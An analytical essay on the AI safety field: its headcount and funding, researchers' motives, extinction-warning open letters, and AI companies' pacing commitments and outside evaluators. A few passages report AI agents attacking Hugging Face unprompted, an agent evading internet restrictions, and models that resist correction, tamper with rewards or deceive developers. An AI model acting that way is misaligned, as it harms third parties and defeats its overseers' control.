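The most detailed headcount, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same writer estimated a total of 400 for 2022. Company teams make up a small part of the technical figure. The analysis lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, compared with 50 at the UK AI Security Institute.

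These numbers are rough, because the writer found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Readers objected that the list missed Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. One reader put DeepMind's team above 40. Someone at Russell's centre in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought its count was too high, because only about a quarter of the 25 people listed worked on the relevant risks. The count appeared on forums used by the safety community, whose members would mostly like the total to be higher, although they could also use a low figure to argue that the field needs more money.

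Even if the technical figure is too low by half, the true number is small compared with the number of very worried researchers. If the people who did not reply to the 2024 ESPAI had similar views to those who did, about 5,000 people on its mailing list would put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or more. Many employees of safety organisations have never published at those conferences, so fewer people must belong to both groups than either total suggests. Most researchers who see at least a one-in-four chance of AI ending human control evidently work outside safety organisations.

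The number of technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. One reader guessed that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If so, safety organisations are shrinking relative to the rest of the field, even though safety takes up a growing share of the conference programme.

Demand for AI safety training has grown much faster than the field's staff. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received about twenty times as many applications in late 2025 as three years earlier, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. One estimate from inside the field is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a fellowship in 2026, about twice as many as the field employed in 2025.

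Applications are weak evidence about established researchers, since most applicants are young. MATS also pays its participants, and a place there can lead to a job at an AI company. One safety leader complained in February 2026 that most fellowships act as internship programmes for those companies. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two interpretability researchers, joked in 2024 that their subject had become so popular because "there is free pizza", students need advisers, and funders need people to give grants to.

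### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, dominates the grants. Transformer reports that it put more than $205 million into "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, or roughly $100 million a year. In 2015 the two best-known organisations each had about $1 million. The total overstates what safety organisations received, because the recipients include universities and individual researchers as well as non-profits, and it leaves out every other funder. Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, which gives it good access to the figure but is also a connection readers should know about.

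The conference papers show the same concentration. Among the safety papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. But those 120 are only about 5% of the safety papers, so the great majority were apparently written without Open Philanthropy's money.

Governments pay for their own institutes and some university research. In a 2024 interview on the Overthink podcast (*AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*), the sociotechnical researcher Shazeda Ahmed mentions a pool of about $20 million at the U.S. National Science Foundation. Transformer nevertheless describes U.S. federal agencies' interest in alignment research as limited. AI companies pay their safety teams but do not publish their spending in a form that can be added to the foundations' grants. A reliable yearly total for the whole field does not seem to exist.

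There also seems to be no count of gifts from AI researchers themselves. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has long encouraged people to take well-paid jobs and give away 10% or more of their income. Some engineers at AI companies surely do this, but their gifts would be hard to find in the accounts of the organisations that receive them. Researchers also give time. Ahmed says much of the work in the safety community is voluntary, including research that people post on forums in their spare time, and none of it appears in the grant totals.

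### A community with its own institutions

Much of this money and effort has gone through a close-knit community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) calls it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The community's main ideas came from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

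The Princeton team also studied what people in alignment do at work, according to Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy centre. The team started in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and asked who was doing the safety work. It interviewed people in the field and analysed four things that hold the community together: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

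Campus groups, online forums, career advice, forecasts and funding reinforce each other. A computer science student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follow the forums and choose a job on the advice of people met there. Forecasts that AGI is near make the work seem urgent, which makes it seem reasonable to post results on a forum without waiting for peer review. Prizes and grants pay newcomers to produce more of these results. Former members of the campus group then take the ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

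Ahmed found most of her interviewees very earnest. Not all of them considered themselves effective altruists, and she recalls people denying it while wearing the movement's merchandise. Many seemed to want people with whom they could discuss AI risk without stigma. They may have joined the community as much to find friends as because of how great they thought the danger was.

The same closeness put other researchers off. Ahmed reports complaints from computer scientists that the community's terms are vague, its work is too detached from any actual use of AI, and it can rarely point to measurable improvements in safety, as an aircraft engineer could. David Krueger, an AI professor who works on existential risk himself, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit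 them to a religion. Neither remark is about the size of the risk, and a researcher as worried as Krueger could still dislike being recruited.

Ahmed and colleagues are not neutral. Ahmed used to work at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, and the study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* with a similar outlook. The issue's editors, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. But the study's politics matter less than its decision to start with the Future Fund's grants. The fund existed to pay for causes that effective altruists favoured, so anyone who starts there will find a lot of effective altruists. The study describes that community well, but it cannot show how much safety work went on elsewhere.

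### Safety work that does not depend on extinction

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, sorted 383 papers by the kind of risk each addressed. To find them, on 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They then screened the 2,666 results, along with another 117 papers found by following citations from eleven influential ones.

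The largest of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's eight groups covered problems with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when a photograph is blurred. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", covered systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and included a few papers on existential risk. Work on AI systems whose goals differ from people's was in another group, lack of control. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, like the work that makes aircraft and nuclear power stations reliable.

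They think that presenting safety as a project about extinction can exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who do not expect an existential catastrophe to resist safety measures. They still regard existential risk as an important subject.

Their method made this result likely. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and many people who write about robust classifiers would not call themselves safety researchers. The search also left out most preprints and all of the forums, where the community that Ahmed studied publishes much of its work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this omission.

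A paper's subject is also a poor guide to its author's motives. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the eleven influential papers they started from, discusses practical faults such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. Its first author, Dario Amodei, had advised GiveWell on AI risk the year before. Someone worried about extinction may choose a modest, testable problem because colleagues will take it seriously.

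Ahmed's team came away with the opposite impression from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, partly because each group looked where its own kind of safety research was easiest to find. The conference count is useful because it covers every accepted paper, regardless of who funded it. In 2019, about half of the few safety papers came from safety organisations. By 2026, five out of six safety papers had no known link to them. This is the strongest evidence that researchers can support safety by working on it without supporting safety organisations.

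It is less clear how much this work would help prevent a catastrophe. Better interpretability might reveal that a model is deceiving its developers, but a classifier that copes better with blurred photographs probably would not help much.

### Pay, computing power and publication

Big AI companies offer most of the advantages to job-seeking researchers who are worried about AI risk. Companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and they increasingly withhold training code and model sizes. Academics who want to know whether the newest systems are safe often cannot examine how they work internally. Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of chips, but by 2025 a leading model required over 100,000.

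Krueger says many researchers therefore believe they have to work in industry. Transformer adds that they are partly mistaken, because some company employees report having little more access than academics do. But a doctoral student choosing a first job can't easily find out how much access a company would give them.

The average stipend for a computer science doctorate is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Ahmed mentions $400,000 a year as a possible salary for alignment work at Anthropic. The same job at a safety non-profit could therefore be a raise for a student and a large pay cut for an experienced engineer. That may be one reason so many young people apply to the fellowships while the organisations struggle to find senior staff.

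Universities and safety organisations also reward different kinds of writing. Academic careers depend on publications, and conferences take at least three months to accept a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, compares three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Not publishing may be sensible for an organisation that expects AGI within two years, but it could make it harder for a young academic who joined one to become a professor later.

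Working on safety is probably less of a professional disadvantage than it was, because the main conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year. The disadvantage has grown at the companies, which became more restrictive about publication around 2022 as they began to commercialise their research. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Researchers who expected trouble avoided some projects altogether. This is one anonymous account and cannot show how common the problem is, but it suggests that the best-paid safety researchers may also be the least free to report unfavourable findings.

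### Staying at a company to do good

Many people in AI safety think the best place to reduce the danger is inside a leading AI company. According to Ahmed, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, has advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce existential risk. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) describes a common view that Anthropic does the most to make AI go well, followed by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek last.

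The argument for working at an AI developer starts from the premise that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever one researcher does. On this view, the developers' decisions will matter more than anything outsiders write, and only people inside can influence those decisions or test the models early. If a worried researcher leaves, someone less worried will probably take their place.

Suppose Daria is one of 1,000 similar engineers who make a company's models more capable, and the company would need three months to replace her. If she quit, the company would lose a quarter of one person's annual work, or 0.025% of what the engineers do in a year. That would delay it by about two hours. She seems to do more good by staying if that gives her even a small chance of stopping a dangerous release.

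But Daria's influence on the company may be as small as her contribution to its models. One engineer among a thousand rarely decides when a product comes out. The argument is much stronger for someone on a safety team of 40, who can change what the team tests and is harder to replace with someone equally skilled. Many people who use the argument to justify their jobs are probably closer to Daria's position.

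This reasoning also fails if many employees reason the same way. If 300 of the 1,000 engineers are worried and each correctly calculates that leaving by themselves would achieve nothing, all 300 stay. If they left together, they could delay the company by months, and threatening to leave might change its policy without anyone going. The same collective-action problem discourages people from helping safety organisations.

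Whole companies can also reason that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, with worse results. Each can say that it must stay ahead because its rivals are less careful. Transformer calls the public version of this argument "safety-washing", in which executives warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then present their own company's haste as the solution. Some may well be right about their rivals, but if every company accepts the argument, they all develop AI faster.

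Researchers who follow this argument also get the highest salary, the best equipment and the most interesting colleagues, which is a good reason to check the argument for the self-serving bias that Bengio warns about.

In an online discussion of why people who worry about extinction keep working in AI, one participant pointed out that most AI researchers do nothing that seems dangerous. Someone who designs a programming language for statistics, or proves a theorem about decision problems, publishes at the same conferences as people who connect language models to machinery. The world would be no safer if a worried statistician resigned. Other worried researchers stay because they think the benefits are worth the risk. A researcher with a 5% P(doom) may put most of the remaining 95% on futures with cures for cancer and an end to poverty, and most of UCL's respondents thought that AI's benefits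 at least balanced its risks.

Another participant claimed, without offering data, that a significant minority of researchers would accept human extinction if intelligent machines flourished afterwards. A few people do hold this view, but none of the large surveys included a question about it, so nobody knows whether they make up 10% of the field or 0.1%. Ordinary reasons, such as needing an income and finding the work interesting, better explain the behaviour of thousands of people.

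### People who would help but cannot

Some researchers have resigned from AI companies as a public warning, but staying in a job is weak evidence of what a person believes. A researcher may have applied to every safety organisation and been rejected by all of them. Suppose, to use invented but cautious figures, that fellowships accept one application in ten and each applicant tries four programmes. Filling 2,000 places would then mean turning away about 3,000 people, nearly three times as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. A staffing survey would count all of them as non-supporters.

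Safety leaders who met in February 2026 broadly agreed that the field was short of talent, not money. The organisations mostly lack experienced people who can supervise others, and they cannot take on more beginners until they find some, so they reject many applicants. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a small research group, told Transformer that it is much easier to hire someone he already knows. Many of the jobs are around San Francisco and London, so a researcher in Nairobi or Jakarta may need a visa as well as personal contacts. Government posts can require citizenship or a security clearance, and policy jobs often mean living in Washington or Brussels.

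Donations would be a fairer test of willingness to help for researchers who cannot move abroad, because they can still send money. But doctoral students have little to give, and senior researchers with savings may have heard that the field is short of talent and could reasonably conclude that it does not need their money.

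## What prominent figures say and do when they warn of extinction

Most of the researchers in these counts have never explained their choices in public, but some famous ones have warned about AI in open letters. What signatories did afterwards is usually better evidence of their beliefs than their signatures, because none of the five main letters and statements required them to give money, change jobs or help a safety organisation. Even so, journalists often treat the signatures as a measure of how frightened the field is.

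### Five statements

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised three of the five statements. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the shortest, and employees of AI companies signed the most recent.

| Statement | What signatories asked for | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter on research priorities, January 2015 | Research to make AI robust and beneficial | Researchers and their funders |
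| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A few AI companies, or governments if they refused |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Worldwide priority for reducing the risk | Nobody in particular |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Governments |
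| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | An international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | The U.S. government |

People with almost any opinion about AI could agree with the 2015 letter, even those trying to build AGI. DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, all signed it.

The pause letter was much more specific, applying only to the few companies that could train something more powerful than GPT-4. A professor of robotics could sign it without having to stop any of their own work. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI published the letter on 22 March 2023 and collected over 50,000 signatures in less than two months.

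In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others in signing a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reproduces the statement. The signatories did not say how large the risk was or who should reduce it, so people who wanted to stop all work on AGI and people who wanted to build it first could both sign.

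The 2025 statement would have hurt the companies far more, since a ban on superintelligence would end their most ambitious work. Hinton and Bengio backed it, as did Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and an adviser to the Pope (Transformer, *The AI midterms have already begun*). The three company heads who had signed the extinction statement did not sign this one. Their choices were consistent, because someone can think a technology might kill everyone and still expect to make it safe.

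"Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July 2026, all of them at companies that build the most advanced AI (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Amodei was one of them. By 2 August it had 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signatories wanted the U.S. government to support work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for slowing down if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

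The employees who signed the letter had a good reason to turn to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, a collective-action problem like Ana's, which a rule binding all of them would solve. Signing was also fairly safe, since employees risk little by agreeing with their employers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the following day.

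This letter comes closest of the five to a request to support safety organisations, because somebody would have to develop the tools, and METR is an obvious candidate. But a signatory could just as well want a government agency to develop them.

### Alexander's list of worried experts

People have used quotations in much the same way as signatures. In early 2015 several press articles argued that outsiders such as Musk and Stephen Hawking feared AI, but the researchers who built it did not. The articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, especially LeCun and Andrew Ng, who then worked at the Chinese company Baidu. In May 2015 Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which he described as a "counter-list".

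He included only prestigious researchers in AI or machine learning who had made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence or about a near-term singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence. He listed ten living people, along with Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good. One of the ten, Richard Sutton, co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning and had told an FLI conference that human-level AIs "will not be under our control".

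Alexander found several sincere and well-qualified researchers who were worried, and even one is enough to refute the claim that no real expert worries. But he could not show how common the worry was, because he left out everyone who did not share it. If 2,000 researchers were prestigious enough to qualify, he could have written the same list whether ten of them were worried or a thousand.

Alexander's criteria also covered people who expected superintelligence but did not fear it. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's "evolutionary heirs". In the passage Alexander quotes, Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Legg's doctorate, describes how an explosion of machine intelligence might happen but says almost nothing about whether anyone should try to prevent it.

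One reader compared the people on the list to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, since people optimistic about a subject are more likely to go into it. Alexander replied that if critics called AI researchers biased and everyone else ignorant, they would have nobody left to trust. Another reader pointed out that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons. That is logically correct, and a reason to examine the arguments instead of counting the people who accept them.

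Another objection was that Hawking and Musk had joined a public movement about AI risk, while AI researchers had not. Alexander's entries mostly support this. Russell sat on the advisory boards of FLI and the Cambridge centre, Legg had signed FLI's letter, and Steve Omohundro ran his own small think tank. Alexander mentions no tie to a safety organisation for the other seven, though he was not looking for them and may have left some out.

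When Krakovna summarised the collection for FLI, she quoted the selection criteria but called it a "comprehensive review" of prominent researchers' opinions. She concluded that "AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good", a claim about the whole profession based on a short list of selected names. The claim had some support, since Alexander had also quoted two sceptics, LeCun and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, who thought some precautions were worthwhile. But it was a guess until someone surveyed researchers, and in the 2016 ESPAI only 48% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority.

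Sceptics also appealed to expert opinion. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys of AI researchers, then surveyed AI researchers himself to refute him. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that Etzioni had not addressed the explanation of the danger in Bostrom's book.

### Why people signed the pause letter

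Few people ask signatories what they meant. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked them in spring 2023, within weeks of the pause letter. They emailed 143 early signatories, many of them at MIT. Of these, 37 contributed something, and the students spoke to 21.

Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Many interviewees still sympathised with the idea, and Peter Reiner, a professor who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought stepping back would be wise. Others considered six months the wrong remedy, but all the interviewees thought AI development was moving too fast.

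Few agreed with most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

The signatories mainly wanted the letter to draw attention to the risks. Some also hoped to give cautious people inside the companies an excuse to slow down. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he did not think a thousand signatures alone would make any difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if no pause followed.

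A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenarios in the letter. They talked about misinformation, fraud, weapons, lost jobs and people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. Andrew Barto, who wrote the reinforcement-learning textbook with Sutton, complained that no civil engineer would test a new kind of bridge by letting the public use it. James Koppel, a software engineer, worried most about extinction but said the aim had been to bring together as many people as possible on some common ground.

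The students wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and the sample is too small for percentages to mean much. People who regretted signing may also have been less willing to talk. But a few cases are enough to show that some of the hundreds of prominent people FLI personally asked to sign did so while rejecting its reasons. A signature on the pause letter therefore doesn't establish that the signer thought AI might kill everyone, let alone that they supported FLI.

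The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement is better evidence of belief than a letter with more demands, because it asks for very little and contains nothing else to agree with. Each added demand makes a signature stronger evidence of willingness to act, but also makes it harder to tell which demand the signatory cared about.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that is credible because faking it would require a large sacrifice. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of researchers are seriously worried about extinction. If 90% of worried researchers and 80% of the others would sign a harmless statement, a signature raises the chance that a researcher is worried from 50% to only 53%. If 20% of worried researchers but only 1% of the others would resign from a well-paid job in protest, a resignation raises the chance to 95%. Staying in the job lowers it only to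 45%, because most worried researchers stay too.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. He gave up less by leaving than most people would have, since he was 75, famous and ready to retire. He also told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He probably risked more by saying this than by leaving, because his reputation rests on that work.

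Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Anthropic went public about ten weeks later, so he might have made a lot of money by waiting. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, partly credits his resignation with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream.

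Both resignations are good evidence that the two men believe their warnings, but leaving a company does not by itself help a safety organisation.

### Company heads who warn and build

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement and kept developing more powerful AI. Musk signed the pause letter and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. xAI has since raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The round, which investors funded, was two thousand times the size of Musk's $10 million gift to FLI in 2015.

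Continuing to build AI is a poor test of whether executives believe their own warnings of extinction. An executive who talks about extinction only to make the product sound powerful would keep building it, and so would one who thinks the company is reducing the danger.

Legg warned about AI long before he had a company to promote. TIME reported in 2023 that he talked to job applicants at DeepMind about the risks of AGI, and that these conversations made Lila Ibrahim, who later became its chief operating officer, worry about her children's future. Legg led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety. He still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and a 70% chance that he and others would have solved alignment by then. If the two were independent, the chance of human-level AI arriving by 2028 with alignment unsolved would be about 15%. That is an alarming figure from someone trying to build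 human-level AI, but his conduct makes sense if he thought the danger would be greater without him.

Amodei has given the fullest version of this defence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so a careful company can reduce it by setting an example that others have to match. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When new employees say that one of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become interested in the practice.

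He admits that it works better for a company in the lead, and that a leading company also speeds up everyone else. Whether Anthropic has done more good than harm depends on which effect is larger, and nobody outside the industry can measure either well. The argument about authoritarian powers is also weaker than it seems when applied to one company's decision. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier. If so, Anthropic's departure would immediately leave OpenAI in front, not China. Amodei could reply that OpenAI is less careful, but then his argument would depend mainly on rivalry between American companies.

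He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise would be more convincing if he said what evidence would persuade him.

### The call to slow down

In the September essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

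He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense" at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models for this purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but it was also convenient for his company, which released its first chatbot the same month the pause letter was published.

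The plan has three steps:

1. Every leading AI company lets outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step of CEO Dario Amodei's three-step plan, admitting evaluators. The other steps depend on people Anthropic does not control, so promising to support them requires little of the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

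OpenAI had already paused some of its training by the end of July. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to do so, and called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In September OpenAI stopped more training after an agent got round its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model planned for release in October. Holding back a product is expensive, but any company has ordinary reasons to stop training a system that breaks into other people's computers, so the pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI's executives fear extinction.

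### What Anthropic has done since October 2026

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares started trading. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants laws to slow the industry down. He says Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

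Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie between the start of full self-improvement and some critical level of ability. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the six waits would total 12 weeks, far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Under his proposed law, they would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to that goal. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

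The six-week delay may not have hurt Anthropic much either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and that it kept releasing products. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the share price rose about 8% on the news. An index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them. The rise therefore does not prove that investors liked the delay, but it gives no sign that they saw it as a sacrifice.

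But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October. Companies can get into legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, so the filing is stronger evidence of a real delay than anything in the essay.

Anthropic also let METR study its internal data from mid-August to late October, separately from the evaluators Amodei had promised. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the overall acceleration.

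Amodei could still have been sincere despite this finding, since he had given faster progress as a reason to slow down. But METR saw no bottleneck likely to slow Anthropic within a year, so any slowdown would have to be deliberate. Anthropic let METR publish this two weeks before the company's shares started trading, which it would probably have avoided if it cared only about its share price. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

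The evaluators Amodei had promised started work in October. Six METR employees got office space, company computers and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without approval, though Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can say publicly whether it thinks such cuts were justified. Only METR has this status so far. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

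The commitment to invite inspectors is a better signal than the 14-day wait, because inspections are riskier for a company with something to hide. It is also the only commitment in these letters and essays that has clearly helped a safety organisation. The organisation, METR, takes no payment from AI companies, so the help is in the form of access.

Evaluators may still get less access than Amodei promised. In December, thezvi praised both companies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* for letting evaluators in, but judged that neither was giving them the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

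## How critics, the public and governments read the warnings

Outsiders have understood warnings of extinction in at least five ways: as honest alarm, as advertising, as lobbying for rules that would hurt competitors, as a distraction from the harm AI already does, and as a mistake by people who can build AI but are poor judges of how it will affect the world. Evidence for one reading rarely rules out the others, because a sincere warning can still help sell software or crowd out other news, and a warning can be correct even if it is self-interested.

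### Honest alarm and advertising

Some prominent critics of the warnings accept that they are sincere. In the 2023 Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues grant that most researchers who raise the alarm probably have real concerns, but think they have not considered the side effects of raising it in public. Three of the four belong to Mila, the institute founded by Bengio, who is one of the researchers raising the alarm.

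Anonymous surveys are the best evidence that researchers' warnings are sincere, because respondents gain no publicity or customers from their answers. In the 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), nearly 400 conference authors gave at least a 25% chance of catastrophe. Sincerity is harder to establish for executives, whose companies benefit if people think their products are powerful.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell called the pause letter hype in a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the software can do and make people imagine a sentient being behind the text. Users then trust the answers too much and blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it, so a warning could help the company even if nobody intended that.

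The letter was an odd advertisement, though, because it asked companies to stop making their best product. Voters who had heard the warnings were not eager for more AI either. In July 2023, 72% of U.S. voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. The institute campaigns for caution, but YouGov did the polling. Fear might still impress investors and business customers, who matter more to an AI company than the average voter does, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

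### Rules that would hurt rivals

Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, suspected that the pause letter helped OpenAI's competitors. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, he pointed out that a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 applied mainly to OpenAI, and that many signatories worked for companies that could use the six months to catch up. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell similarly said that the letter's account of AI benefited FLI's supporters. Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI, and Musk publicly launched xAI a few months after the letter. But very few of the letter's 50,000 signatories can have had a competing model to protect.

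Critics often accuse the leading AI companies of frightening governments into passing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that big companies were using the fear of extinction to argue for laws that would damage open-source AI. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a similar strategy in October 2025. Yann LeCun made much the same accusation the next month, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a cyberattack.

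The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a hypothetical safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.01% of it and a company with $500 million would lose 1%. A lobbyist who wanted to use such a law against small rivals would oppose exemptions for them. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, so its support for that law is weak evidence for the charge. The law could still hurt a medium-sized competitor more than Anthropic.

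A company's motives are also weak evidence of whether a rule is good. Strict certification protects Boeing and Airbus by making it very expensive to start a rival, but passengers would still be unwise to fly in uncertified planes.

### Distraction from present harms

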